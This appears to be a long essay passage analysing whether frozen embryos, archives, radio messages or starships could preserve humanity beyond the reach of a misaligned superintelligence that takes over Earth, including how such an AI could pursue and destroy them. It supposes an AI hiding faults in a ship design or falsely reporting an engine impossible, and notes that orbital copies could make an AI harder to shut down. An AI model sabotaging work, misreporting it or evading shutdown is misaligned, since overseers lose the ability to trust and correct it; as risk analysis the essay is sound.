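Living cells repair much of the damage that radiation does to their DNA, but frozen cells can't, so the damage builds up until they thaw. This hardly matters on Earth. *Genome cryopreservation* describes experiments in which researchers exposed more than 5,000 frozen eight-cell mouse embryos to gamma rays for up to five years. The highest doses matched about 2,000 years of normal background radiation. The embryos survived thawing as well as unexposed ones, and the mice that grew from them bred normally and passed on no detectable excess of mutations.

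Embryos on a starship would absorb those 2,000 years' worth of radiation much sooner. *Optimal timing for frozen-thawed embryo transfer* gives the highest dose as 2 gray, where one gray is one joule of radiation energy absorbed per kilogram. In *Germline transmission of cryopreserved mouse spermatogonial stem cells*, Kanatsu-Shinohara, Yamamoto and colleagues (2025) measured 0.00031 gray per day beside samples on the International Space Station. At that rate embryos would absorb 2 gray in about 18 years and about 48 gray on a 420-year voyage. These figures probably understate the harm on a starship, because the station orbits inside the Earth's magnetic field, which turns away many cosmic rays, and because the heavy particles in cosmic rays do more harm per gray than gamma rays.

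Reproductive cells have done well in the station's freezers so far. Kanatsu-Shinohara and colleagues kept mouse sperm stem cells there for 181 days. Between 50% and 60% survived thawing, similar to control cells on Earth, and the researchers found no extra DNA damage. They transplanted the cells into infertile mice, which fathered young by natural mating.

Freeze-dried mouse sperm has spent longer in orbit. Sayaka Wakayama's team first kept it on the station for 288 days. *Effects of space flight on sperm function and integrity* puts the radiation there at about 100 times the level on Earth and reports slightly more DNA damage than in the controls. The sperm still produced healthy young, as did a later batch after 5 years and 10 months. The team concluded from X-ray tests on the ground that sperm would keep for more than 200 years in space, according to the abstract quoted in Inverse's *Just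 keep swimming*. That is plausible, since mouse sperm can stay fertile after 25 gray, which would take about 220 years to absorb at the station's rate. But X-rays don't fully reproduce the effects of cosmic rays, and radiation outside the Earth's magnetic shield is 50 to several thousand times the level on the ground, according to Smithsonian Magazine.

Sperm is the easy case because it tolerates far more radiation than most cells. A colony would also need eggs, and researchers still had to test frozen eggs and embryos, according to *'Space pups'* (2021), a news report on the longer experiment.

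Two experiments on mouse embryos in orbit have since been published, with conflicting results on radiation damage. Ruden and Rappolee (2024) compare them in *Effects of gravity, microgravity or microgravity simulation on early mouse embryogenesis*. A Chinese team grew 3,400 fresh two-cell embryos on a satellite for 64 hours. Fewer than normal reached the blastocyst stage, when an embryo is ready to implant, and those that did had broken DNA. A Japanese team sent 720 frozen embryos to the space station, where an astronaut thawed them and grew half in weightlessness and half in a centrifuge imitating Earth's gravity. These embryos had absorbed about ten times as much radiation, but the team found no such breaks.

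The fresh embryos went through the shaking of launch unfrozen, which may explain the difference. In the Japanese experiment, bacteria and leftover antifreeze killed embryos or slowed their growth. In both cases the embryos had absorbed at most a few thousandths of a gray, so neither result gives much evidence about the effects of 48 gray.

Shielding could solve the problem, but it would make the cargo much heavier. The Earth's atmosphere puts about 10 tonnes of air above every square metre of ground. Giving a container the size of a football that much protection in every direction would take a ball of iron weighing roughly 90 tonnes. A ball of water would avoid some of the secondary particles that cosmic rays knock out of metal, but it would be 20 metres across and weigh about 4,200 tonnes. A 420-year voyage might need less shielding, since the dose would only have to be cut to about a twenty-fourth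 to stay within what mouse embryos have survived. That could still take tens of tonnes of shielding for a fiftieth of a gram of embryos.

Genetic information sent as data would not need the shielding, because a computer can store many copies and compare them to correct errors. The geneticist Craig Venter suggested sending human genomes in fragments and reassembling them on arrival, according to Popular Science's *Let’s Reconstitute Humans From Genomes Launched Into Space!*. Hein and Baxter describe a similar scheme, in which a machine prints DNA from stored data and inserts it into stem cells. Researchers can already produce DNA from a digital file, but nobody has made a person this way. The probe would also still need the freezer, because the stem cells have to survive the voyage.

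### Archives

An archive of text, pictures and genomes needs no life support, and a durable one needs no power either. The two Voyager probes, which NASA launched in 1977, carry gold-plated copper records of sounds, images and greetings, and have left the inner solar system for good. At its speed of about 17 km per second, Voyager 1 would take some 75,000 years to cover the distance to Proxima Centauri, and an AI could easily catch it.

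Most recent projects aim for the Moon. In 2018 Turchin and Denkenberger proposed burying data and samples of human DNA under the lunar surface, where they might last 100 million years. A large geometric pattern of trenches or small craters would mark the place. The archive was meant for a new civilisation that might evolve on Earth after ours, and would ideally explain how humanity had died. Small packages could travel cheaply on landers already going to the Moon. The plan is sensible for a pandemic or an asteroid, but an AI that expanded without limit might well dig up the Moon, and would leave no new civilisation to read the archive.

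The Arch Mission Foundation, an American non-profit, has tried several times to put a library on the Moon. The first library was a stack of 25 nickel discs, each thinner than a human hair, holding about 30 million pages. A reader would need a microscope for the first few layers, which contain instructions for decoding the digital layers beneath. It was aboard the Israeli lander Beresheet, which crashed on the Moon in April 2019, and the foundation thinks the discs probably survived. Another copy was lost in January 2024, when the American lander Peregrine leaked propellant and burned up over the Pacific. A month later the lander Odysseus delivered an archive to the surface near the Moon's south pole, although it broke a leg and tipped over. These outcomes suggest that an archive can survive a bad landing but still depends on the spacecraft reaching the Moon.

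A nickel library of about 100 grams would be the easiest physical seed to send fast. Accelerating it to 0.1c would take about as much energy as the world uses in two seconds, and reaching 0.99c would take less than an hour's worth. But no existing machine could deliver that energy to it. The library would also need a shield, because at 0.1c a dust grain weighing a millionth of a gram hits with the energy of about 100 grams of TNT.

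### A message at the speed of light

A radio or laser message travels at the speed of light, so no probe launched after it can catch it. An anonymous forum post, *AI Safety without Alignment*, proposes a last resort called "Escape", in which humans would send their biological information into space at or near that speed. Eventually, the expansion of space would put it beyond the reach of anything leaving Earth. The author concedes that humans could never get the information back either, but finds comfort in knowing that it would "live on" in the universe.

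One commenter had expected the post to be nonsense but was partly persuaded. They suggested that beaming out detailed information about humanity, in the hope that someone picks it up, might suit a group like the Long Now Foundation, which promotes very long-term thinking and was not working on extinction risks anyway. This is a fair reply to the objection that seeds draw talent away from preventing a takeover. A message also suits short timelines, because existing transmitters could send it.

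For large amounts of data, sending a physical archive can take less energy than transmitting the data by radio. Suppose the sender and receiver are 10 light years apart, each has a radio dish 100 metres across, and they use a wavelength of 3 cm. Only about one part in 10^23 of the transmitted energy lands on the receiving dish, so even with a good receiver each bit takes about 360 joules to send. A human genome has about 3.2 billion letters, or 6.4 billion bits, so a one-megawatt transmitter needs 27 days to send one. Sending the 30 million pages of the nickel library this way would take about four times as much energy as accelerating the discs to 0.1c.

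The table compares the four cargoes, assuming 1,000 people in the crew and 10,000 embryos on the embryo ship. The embryo ship's mass includes Hein and Baxter's computer and an iron shield, but not wombs or living quarters.

| Cargo | Mass | Longest test so far | What it needs on arrival | Energy, in time at present world use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living crew | 100,000 tonnes | 1 year in a sealed habitat | A place to live | 70 years, for 0.1c without braking |
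| Frozen embryos | At least 330 tonnes | 30 years in a freezer on Earth | Wombs, and someone to raise the children | 12 weeks, for 0.1c without braking |
| Nickel archive | 0.1 kg | 49 years in space, for Voyager's metal records | A finder who can read it | 2 seconds, for 0.1c without braking |
| Radio message, one genome | None | Never received, as far as anyone knows | A receiver able and willing to act | 0.1 seconds, over 10 light years |

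The message has no mass and needs the least energy, but what happens on arrival depends entirely on the civilisation that receives it. On Garrett's optimistic figures, the galaxy holds only one or two civilisations able to communicate. If the nearest were 30,000 light years away, each bit would need nine million times as much energy as it does over 10 light years. Sending one genome that far would take 12 days of world energy use, and would reach for only one star among more than a hundred billion. Larger dishes or a laser would reduce the energy needed by narrowing the beam, but a narrower beam is harder to aim. A message also passes each star only once, so a civilisation that switches on its first radio telescope a day too late will miss it, whereas an archive can remain for millions of years until someone finds it.

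Even if somebody received the message, they would have to work out that it describes an organism, build a cell that can read human DNA, and grow a child in conditions they have never seen. They would also need a reason to do all this. The AI could send its own message to the same star. It would arrive later, but the recipients might still be deciding what to do, and a persuasive superintelligence could tell them that the first message was a trap.

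## How much head start is available

A radio message could be sent tomorrow, but a crew or frozen embryos need a ship, which may not be ready before the AI is. If a seed leaves ten years before a takeover and the AI then needs two years to build and launch a fast enough pursuer, the head start is twelve years.

### How soon a ship could leave

The fastest object leaving the solar system is Voyager 1, at about 17 km per second, or 0.00006c. A seed that left at that speed ten years before a takeover would be about five light hours away by then, not much farther out than Neptune.

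Heller (2017), in *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, calculated that top speeds doubled every 15 years between a steam locomotive of 1804, which moved at about a metre per second, and Voyager 1. If that continued, ships would reach 0.01c around 2130 and 0.2c in 2191. Heller does not claim that it will continue, and there is good reason to doubt it. He dates Voyager's speed to 2015, but the probe left Earth in 1977 and nothing has left the solar system faster since. At that rate, top speeds should have risen almost tenfold since 1977.

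Breakthrough Starshot was supposed to beat the trend by about 150 years. The project planned to use a giant laser to push sails weighing a few grams to 0.2c, with a first launch around 2040. But *How a Billionaire's Plan to Reach Another Star Fell Apart*, in Scientific American, quotes the project's director as saying it was "on hold", and the magazine found no more funding or large meetings. The physicist James Benford disputes the magazine's verdict in *Starshot Is a Success (Part I)* (2026), saying that the project paused in 2024 to restructure after meeting its first goal, which was to check whether any problem would rule the idea out. Even if he is right, a launch in 2040 now looks unlikely. A ten-gram craft also couldn't carry more than a tenth of the nickel library, let alone a freezer. Centauri Dreams' *Starshot Is a Success (Part II)* (2026) mentions worked examples of sails more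 than 100 metres across that could carry people, but places them in future centuries.

Government programmes have much nearer targets than other stars. The Planetary Society's *'Ignition'* (2026) reports that NASA has paused its planned station in lunar orbit to focus on a surface base, with a crewed flight every six months. The writer Paul Gilster, quoted in Principium's *Interstellar News* (2026), says that any interstellar mission in the next thirty years or so would be "shooting blind", because astronomers know so little about the planet orbiting Proxima Centauri. He would first send a telescope to the region where the Sun's gravity focuses light, which begins about 650 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is. At Voyager 1's speed, the telescope would take about 180 years to get there.

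A forecast based on energy gives even later dates than Heller's. Millis (2011), in *Energy, Incessant Obsolescence, and the First Interstellar Missions*, found that world energy production grew by 1.89% a year from 1980 to 2007, and that the Space Shuttle in its busiest year used about one part in 770,000 of American energy. If growth continued and the whole world gave the same share of its energy to a starship, a colony ship for 500 people could launch around 2200. A ten-tonne probe that took 71 years to reach Alpha Centauri and stopped there could not launch until about 2460. Both dates assume a perfectly efficient engine. Plausible variations in growth put the colony ship's launch anywhere between 2106 and 4220.

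The colony ship would be a poor seed because it is slow. Millis gives it only enough speed to escape the Sun's gravity, about 42 km per second at the Earth's distance, and it would slow to about 8 km per second by the time it passed Neptune.

His dates also reflect priorities more than the amount of energy available. The colony ship would need about as much energy as the world now uses in 20 minutes, and the probe about as much as it uses in two days. A frightened government could supply that long before 2200, but it would still have no engine that could turn the energy into speed.

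### How soon a takeover could come

AI forecasters measure the time left in years or decades. The most detailed recent evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Anthropic is one of the leading companies building them. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's team spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. They tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, and saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

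The estimate is rough. Different ways of analysing the benchmarks give from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, and including models from other companies lowers the figure to 1.4. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how much it supports the conclusion.

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the pace at which models improve would take a far larger speed-up in the researchers' own work. Models improve through better algorithms and more computing power, so if only algorithmic progress has sped up, it must be two to three times as fast as before. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally, the researchers must be working faster by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. The easy discoveries also run out sooner, which raises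 Cotra's rough estimate to ten. Anthropic's staff report a speed-up of about 12 times in informal polls. If these gains compound, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI that could replace all of a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) cites a separate extrapolation from Anthropic's figures, in which the company's research is almost fully automated by the end of 2027. These forecasts can change quickly. Less than three months earlier, under the most aggressive of Lifland and colleagues' models, the present speed-up had less than a 4% chance of happening by November.

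The economist Karthik Tadepalli first endorsed METR's findings and then had second thoughts. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that the findings concern the automation of AI research, and that an AI could excel at this and still lack the data to master other fields. Tadepalli also suspects that Anthropic has been running many more experiments, which would explain part of the speed-up. And if AI made each researcher seven times faster, the company should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. Asked a similar question, researchers at OpenAI gave answers that imply a speed-up of only about 1.3 times.

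Tadepalli's last point is a good reason to distrust the staff polls, but forecasts of slow progress have a poor record too. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checked 18 months of predictions and found that professional forecasters, AI experts and the public had all underestimated progress. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as events they expected in six months took six to 18 months.

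Other forecasts are spread over decades. According to *Futures of Intelligence* (2026), AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave machines an even chance of reaching a high level of general intelligence by 2047, and users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected the first general AI in July 2033. A few months later, the Metaculus forecast was November 2030. None of these forecasts is about takeover, which might come years after superintelligence or never. Still, 2047 is 59 years before the earliest date Millis gives for even the slow colony ship. On present trends, a fast ship would be ready first only if AI took far longer than most forecasters expect.

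### The wait calculation

The designers of an ordinary starship have a reason to delay launch, because a faster ship that leaves later might arrive first and make the original crew's journey a waste. Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, calls this an incentive trap, since a civilisation that always expects faster ships might never send one. He shows that there is a best time to leave.

Suppose a trip would take τ years with today's ships, and speeds double every h years. After a wait of t years the trip takes τ/2^(t/h), so the total time to arrival is t + τ/2^(t/h). Each extra year of waiting shortens the trip by a fraction of about (ln 2)/h. Waiting longer therefore brings arrival forward as long as the trip would still take more than h/ln 2 years, which is about 22 years with Heller's doubling time of 15. A crew facing a 100-year trip would arrive soonest, after 55 years, by waiting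 33 and travelling for 22. Kennedy assumed much slower growth. For Barnard's Star, six light years away, he recommended leaving in about 635 years and travelling for 145 (quoted in Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap*, 2020).

A seed is meant to ensure that humanity survives, so being overtaken by other people is no loss. In A. E. van Vogt's 1944 story "Far Centaurus", a crew takes 500 years to reach Alpha Centauri and finds that humans who left later have already settled there. But if a misaligned superintelligence overtakes the seed, it may kill the crew, and any seed still waiting on Earth for a better engine will probably never leave.

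Suppose planners knew a takeover was 40 years away and wanted the seed to be as far from Earth as possible when the takeover happened. A ship that left now would travel for 40 years. A ship that left in about 18 years would be 2.3 times as fast and would get about a quarter farther in the remaining 22 years. A ship that left in 35 years would be five times as fast but would cover less than two-thirds of the first ship's distance. The best launch date is again h/ln 2, or about 22 years, before the takeover, so if the takeover is closer than that, every year of waiting reduces the distance the ship can cover.

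Nobody knows when a takeover would happen, so planners have to compare the yearly risk of one with the yearly improvement in ships. If the risk is 10% a year, the chance that people can still launch after ten years is 35%. A seed launched then would have to be nearly three times as likely to survive as one launched now to justify the wait, but on Heller's trend it would be only 1.6 times as fast.

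At lower levels of risk, it is better to wait. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that experts put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe at 2% by 2050, which is less than 0.1% a year. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put the chance of human extinction in the next few decades at 25%, or about 1% a year if he means 30 years. On Heller's trend, ships get 4.7% faster each year, so waiting is better under both estimates, provided that a seed's chance of survival rises in proportion to its speed. Someone who expects a takeover in 2028 would want to launch at once, but has no ship worth launching. An early launch makes sense only if the takeover is expected before a better ship can be built and the available ship has some chance of escaping. Waiting gains almost nothing for the senders of a radio message, however, because the message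 will never travel faster than it does today.

Kennedy warned travellers not to delay in the hope of a sudden breakthrough. In a passage quoted by Centauri Dreams, he argued that overall growth comes from many fields, so a discovery in one is unlikely to change the total much. AI challenges this argument more seriously than a new kind of engine would, because it could speed up work in all the fields at once. Planners might reasonably expect ships to improve suddenly, but perhaps only once an AI is capable of taking over.

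### How quickly the AI could follow

Nobody has seen a fully automated economy, so estimates of how quickly one could double rest on comparisons. World energy production, growing at 1.89% a year, doubles in 37 years. A solar panel generates the energy used to make it in roughly a year, so an economy that used all its solar power to make more panels could double in about a year if its mines, factories and robots kept up. Duckweed, a small floating plant, can double its mass in a few days, so much faster doubling is physically possible, but no one knows how to build a factory that doubles that quickly.

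Millis's missions need about 5 to 15 doublings of world energy production. The table shows how long those would take at three rates of growth, if starships continued to get no more than the Shuttle's share of that energy.

| Mission | Doublings needed | Doubling every 37 years | Doubling every year | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colony ship for 500, perfect engine | 5 | 170 years | 5 years | 5 months |
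| Ten-tonne probe to Alpha Centauri, perfect engine | 12 | 440 years | 12 years | 1 year |
| The same probe with an advanced rocket | 15 | 540 years | 15 years | 15 months |

An AI in control of the world would have no reason to keep to the Shuttle's share. It could power the ten-tonne probe with about 0.5% of the energy the world now uses in a year, without waiting for energy use to grow. It could also send smaller probes. Heller calculates that China's Three Gorges Dam, one of the world's largest power stations, produces enough energy in 100 seconds to bring a ten-gram probe to 0.07c, if all of it went into the probe. At that speed, a direct hit would release as much energy as about 540 tonnes of TNT. Steering something so small into a distant ship would be extremely hard, but the AI could send thousands.

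The head start would depend mainly on how long the AI took to design and build a launcher. Fast industrial growth would shorten that time by supplying the machinery. The Apollo programme put people on the Moon about eight years after the United States decided to try. Anyone who counts on a head start of more than ten years is assuming that a superintelligence with a whole planet's factories would take longer than Apollo did.

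The AI might even be able to chase the seed with the launcher that humans built. A laser that pushed a seed to 0.1c could push much lighter pursuers to higher speeds, and it would still be there after the takeover. The launch team could destroy the laser once the seed had left, but then they couldn't use it to launch a second seed, and the AI might still have the plans. If someone could build a seed with its own fusion rocket, it would leave no launcher behind.

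### AI that is already in space

The AI might not have to start from the ground. In November 2025 Starcloud launched a satellite carrying a single Nvidia H100, a powerful AI chip. Two months later SpaceX asked US regulators for permission to launch up to a million computing satellites. Elon Musk has since talked about the Starmind network, and IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) reports that he said humanity's success could include spreading superintelligence beyond Earth.

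One chip is a long way from a million satellites, and even the full network could not chase anything. Satellites in low orbit carry computers and solar panels but no mines or factories, so an AI running on them would depend on Earth for every replacement part. The more immediate effect of orbital computing might be an earlier takeover. People cannot walk up to a satellite and unplug it, so an AI with copies in orbit could be harder to stop while it was still fairly weak.

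Industry on the Moon would make pursuit much faster. With factories there, an AI could build launchers where there is no air and gravity is a sixth of the Earth's, and it would not need to take control of the Earth first. Some people argue that moving AI off the planet would improve safety, because it could then grow without competing with humans for land and power. That may be true for the people who stay, but it would shorten a departing seed's head start.

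Launching a million satellites would take a large fleet of cheap rockets, which could also lift the parts of a seed probe into orbit. But cheap chemical rockets would not increase the probe's cruising speed.

### Needing an AI to build the ship

Heller's trend reaches 0.2c in 2191, 165 years from now. Launching such a ship within ten years would require progress at 16.5 times the usual pace, which only AI seems likely to make possible. By Cotra's reasoning, if experiments matter as much as thinking in spacecraft design too, making engineers ten times as fast would speed up progress by only the square root of ten, or about 3.2 times. The ship would then be ready in about 52 years. To finish it in ten, engineers would have to work about 270 times as fast as they do now.

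An AI able to design the seed might well be able to take over, and it could then design pursuers just as quickly. It would also know the ship's weaknesses. If it were already misaligned, it could hide a fault that no human engineer would find, or simply report that the engine was impossible. People could choose the destination themselves after the AI had finished and check parts of the design with separate tools, but they would be checking work that was too hard for them to do without the AI.

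The best reply is that building a seed probe takes good engineering tools more than a general superintelligence. Programs that simulate plasma or search for lighter sail materials have no plans of their own and could save years of work. This approach is sensible if there are several decades to build the ship, but much less convincing on a ten-year schedule, because people still have to combine the results into a working vehicle, test it and fix whatever fails.

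Even if Tadepalli is right to doubt that superintelligence will arrive in 2027, the head start may not be much longer. If AI masters AI research first and other fields only slowly, the takeover comes later, but AI also takes longer to help with starships, because spacecraft engineering is one of the slower fields.

A deliberate pause in AI development would extend the head start more directly. Lifland and colleagues want the whole industry to pause frontier development, followed by an international agreement. Each year of such a pause would postpone the takeover by about a year, while work on engines, freezers and artificial wombs continued with existing tools. The pause would have to last many decades for the ship to be ready first, and a world able to sustain it that long might by then have found a way to make the AI safe.

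## Whether pursuing probes would overtake the seed

A faster pursuer will eventually catch the seed, however long the seed's head start. Suppose the seed travels at speed u and the pursuer leaves T years later at a higher speed v, both as fractions of c. When the pursuer leaves, the seed is uT light years away. The pursuer closes that gap at v − u, so it catches the seed uT/(v − u) years after its own launch, uvT/(v − u) light years from Earth.

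A seed bound for a star only has to stay ahead until it arrives. If it travels at a fraction u of light speed, it reaches a star D light years away after D/u years. A pursuer that launches T years later at a fraction v of light speed arrives after T + D/v years, so the seed arrives first if T > D(1/u − 1/v). Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, derives the same condition from the pursuer's side, as the longest a group can delay its launch to build a faster ship and still arrive first.

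The table shows this calculation for four pairs of speeds. The third and fourth columns assume a head start of 20 years. The last column gives the head start the seed would need to reach Proxima Centauri, 4.25 light years away, before the pursuer. All times are by clocks on Earth, and the calculation leaves out the time both ships take to speed up.

| Seed | Pursuer | Catches up after | Distance from Earth | Head start needed for Proxima |
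|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 km per second | 0.1c | 4 days | 0.001 light years | 75,000 years |
| 0.1c | 0.5c | 5 years | 2.5 light years | 34 years |
| 0.5c | 0.99c | 20 years | 20 light years | 4 years |
| 0.99c | 0.999c | 2,200 years | 2,200 light years | 2 weeks |

Only the slowest of these seeds is within reach of present technology. The pursuer would catch a seed travelling at 0.1c little more than halfway to Proxima. A seed at 0.5c would pass Proxima before the pursuer left. If the seed travelled at 0.99c, the pursuer could be only slightly faster, so the chase would last 2,200 years. People on board would age only about 310 years from launch to capture, because clocks on the ship would run about seven times slower than on Earth.

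By the arrival formula, a seed with a 20-year head start must travel at 0.18c or more to reach Proxima before a pursuer moving at 0.99c. The minimum speed rises to 0.30c with a ten-year head start and 0.68c with a two-year one. A head start of more than ten years looks optimistic.

The best-known design for a fast, heavy ship, the British Interplanetary Society's Project Daedalus of the 1970s, would have reached 0.123c, well short of 0.30c. *The Physics of Interstellar Travel* (Bailer-Jones, 2026) describes a fusion rocket weighing more than 50,000 tonnes that would have set off 250 small fuel pellets a second for four years to send 450 tonnes of cargo past Barnard's Star, six light years away. That capacity is enough for an embryo ship, which weighs 330 tonnes without wombs and living quarters. A pursuer at 0.5c would reach the star first unless the ship had a head start of more than 37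 years. Laser fusion experiments have so far released about a ten-thousandth of the energy per pellet that Daedalus needs, at a rate of one or two pellets a day.

Daedalus also had no way to stop, which a seed would need to do. A seed that slows down steadily over the last ten years of its voyage arrives five years later than it would at full speed. If it travels at 0.1c and its pursuer at 0.5c, the head start it needs to reach Proxima first rises from 34 years to 39.

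If ships improved only at their historical pace, Heller's figures imply that a seed travelling at 19.6% of the speed of light would reach Alpha Centauri before any ship launched later. An AI could improve its ships much faster. If it took two years after the seed's launch to develop and launch a ship that travels at 80% of the speed of light, that ship would arrive about seven and a half years after the seed left Earth. The seed would take more than 21 years.

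### Hitting a ship in flight

A pursuer that only has to destroy the seed doesn't need brakes, so it can be far lighter at launch. It doesn't need explosives either. Bailer-Jones notes that anything moving at a tenth of the speed of light could be mistaken for a weapon, though he is worried about how aliens might react to a swarm of human probes.

Aiming is harder. A probe far from Earth can find its position by timing the X-ray pulses of rapidly spinning neutron stars, and Chinese experiments in Earth orbit have done this to within a few tens of kilometres. That is accurate enough for finding a planet, but a ship may be only tens of metres wide, so the pursuer would have to see the ship and steer towards it on its final approach.

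Suppose a pursuer moving at 0.5c is 30 km off course as it approaches a seed moving at 0.1c. The gap shrinks by about 120,000 km every second. If the pursuer first detects the seed from a million km away, it has about eight seconds to correct its course, which takes an acceleration of roughly 90 times the Earth's gravity. If it detects the seed from 100 million km away, it has 14 minutes, and less than a hundredth of the Earth's gravity is enough.

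It could also scatter dust in the ship's path. A disc 60 km across with a one-milligram grain in every square metre would take less than three tonnes of dust. Each grain would hit with the energy of about two tonnes of TNT, and a ship with a front of 100 square metres would hit about a hundred of them.

The seed's best defence is to change course unpredictably. If it changes its sideways speed by one metre per second soon after launch, then 20 years later it will be 630,000 km from where it would have been, which is farther than the Moon is from the Earth. A dust cloud wide enough to hit the seed anywhere within that distance would weigh more than a billion tonnes. The course change uses almost no fuel, but it doesn't work if the AI can still see the seed.

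A laser beam would overtake any seed, but it would spread as it travelled. Bailer-Jones says that launching light sails would take an array of telescopes about a kilometre across. At two light years, an infrared beam from such an array would be roughly 50,000 km wide. To melt a steel hull anywhere in that circle, the laser would need about 100 million times the power that the world now uses. An AI could not produce that much power soon after a takeover, but one that had surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would need only about five millionths of the Sun's output.

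The beam would also have to hit the ship. The AI would see the ship where it was two years earlier, and its beam would take more than two years to reach it. If the ship had meanwhile changed its sideways speed by one metre per second, it would be over 120,000 km from the predicted position, and the beam would miss. A larger array would concentrate the light and save power, but the narrower beam would be even easier to dodge. If it had enough power, the AI might do better to sweep the beam across the whole area where the ship could be.

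Dust and gas limit how fast a pursuer can go. Hoang (2016), in *The interaction of relativistic spacecrafts with the interstellar medium*, calculates that dust can wear away about half a millimetre of a craft's surface on a flight at 0.2c. Bailer-Jones thinks that a centimetre of graphite or quartz should protect a craft at up to 0.1c from all but the largest grains, which nothing would stop. The uncertainty is much greater at higher speeds. *Radiation conditions in relativistic interstellar flight* (2020) warns that no theory describes how a grain hits a target at close to the speed of light, and that a ship might need a thick, heavy bulge of solid material at the front.

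In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's interview *Anders Sandberg on Space Colonization* (2014), Sandberg estimated that a very fast unshielded probe could travel about 3,300 light years (a thousand parsecs) inside the Galaxy before dust was likely to destroy it. The chance of survival falls exponentially with distance. On a chase of 2.5 light years, dust would destroy about one pursuer in a thousand, so it would give a nearby seed almost no protection. About half would survive 2,200 light years, and only about one in 22,000 would survive 33,000 light years. Sandberg thought that shields with every atom in place could solve the problem, but he based this on an informal, unpublished analysis.

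Gas sets a separate limit, because hydrogen atoms hit a fast ship like a beam of radiation. Sandberg calculates that the heat would bring a one-metre cube to the melting point of iron at about 0.997c, while a metre-long needle with a front of one square centimetre could reach 0.99995c. The pursuer at 0.999c in the table would therefore have to be long and thin. A crewed seed at 0.99c would take far more damage than the needle chasing it, because a front of 100 square metres sweeps up a million times as much dust as a front of one square centimetre. If both could reach the highest speed that matter can survive, only light could catch the seed, but a seed carrying people or embryos is unlikely to get near that speed.

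### Probes to every star

So far the AI has had to notice one ship and go after it. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, describe an expansion that takes so few resources that the AI would not need to do either. They argue that the lack of visible aliens is even more puzzling than it seems, because a civilisation could reach billions of galaxies with the resources of one solar system. They assume that people will eventually be able to copy anything found in nature, including living things that reproduce and think, and that any task people can do can be automated.

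The plan starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury, which power mines. The mines throw rock into space, where factories turn it into more solar collectors. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that the collectors are one-third efficient, that a tenth of their power goes into lifting rock, and that each batch takes five years to process and put into orbit. Every new collector speeds up the mining. They calculate that the machines would take Mercury apart completely in 31 years, with most of the mass removed in the last four. Half of the planet would become a swarm of thin mirrors around the Sun.

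The part of each probe that lands and copies itself weighs 30 grams. No one has built anything like it, but Armstrong and Sandberg note that a one-gram acorn can grow into a tree that makes more acorns. Their upper limit is a 1980 design that weighs 500 tonnes and takes 500 years to copy itself. Electromagnetic guns or lasers would launch the probes, so each probe would carry a rocket only for braking. The table shows how long the swarm would have to run to supply the launch energy, assuming half of it is lost.

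| Rocket for braking | Speed | Launch mass with 30 grams | Probes sent | Time to launch, 30 grams | Time to launch, 500 tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 0.5c | 35 tonnes | 230 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 0.8c | 15 tonnes | 1.5 billion | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 0.99c | 5 kg | 165 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |
| None | 0.99c | 1 kg | 165 billion | 24 minutes | 754 years |

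These probes would go to other galaxies, two to each at the lower speeds and 40 to each at 0.99c, where dust is more dangerous. A second wave would send probes to every star in the Milky Way almost simultaneously. Armstrong and Sandberg give no launch time for that wave, but it can be calculated with their method. Sending two fusion-powered probes with the 30-gram replicator to each of the Galaxy's approximately 250 billion stars at 0.5c would take about 37 minutes of the swarm's output.

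The replicator's weight matters a good deal at 0.5c. With the 500-tonne version, launching would take nearly 1,200 years at 0.5c but only 68 days at 0.1c, because slower probes need far less propellant for braking. But even at 0.5c, the swarm could supply the energy for a single 500-tonne replicator and its rocket in less than a tenth of a second.

An AI with such a swarm would send probes to the seed's target star anyway, even if it did not know the seed existed. If the seed left for Proxima at 0.1c on the day of the takeover, and the AI launched nothing until it had finished dismantling Mercury 31 years later, a probe at 0.5c would still arrive almost three years before the seed. The AI could also launch much earlier, since sending a few probes to the nearest stars would need only a tiny part of the swarm.

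Armstrong and Sandberg discuss how a criminal or oppressed group might try to escape a dominant power. The group could send ships in so many directions that the power could not catch them all, or aim for places so distant that the expansion of space would protect it. They suggest that the dominant power's best response is to reach every destination first and leave "police probes" there, even if it has no other use for the place. Sending a hundred seeds instead of one would therefore do little good if they all went to stars. A seed that stayed between the stars would avoid these probes, provided it could survive there and remain unseen.

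Armstrong and Sandberg name two of their model's weak points. If large dust grains between the galaxies were ten times as common as they assume, it would be hard for probes to get beyond our local group of galaxies. The model also depends on very efficient rockets. Sandberg told MIRI that with 500-tonne replicators and a fusion reactor 45% less efficient, launching the 1.5 billion probes would take a billion years.

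Neither problem helps a seed near the Sun very much. To stop from 0.1c, a fusion-powered probe needs a launch mass of 3.3 times its payload, or 5.4 times if the reactor is only half as efficient. A more important assumption for a seed is that machines can run mines and factories in space, and repair themselves, without human help. An AI that still needed people for this would expand much more slowly, but it would also have a reason to keep some people alive.

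### An AI that spreads in short hops

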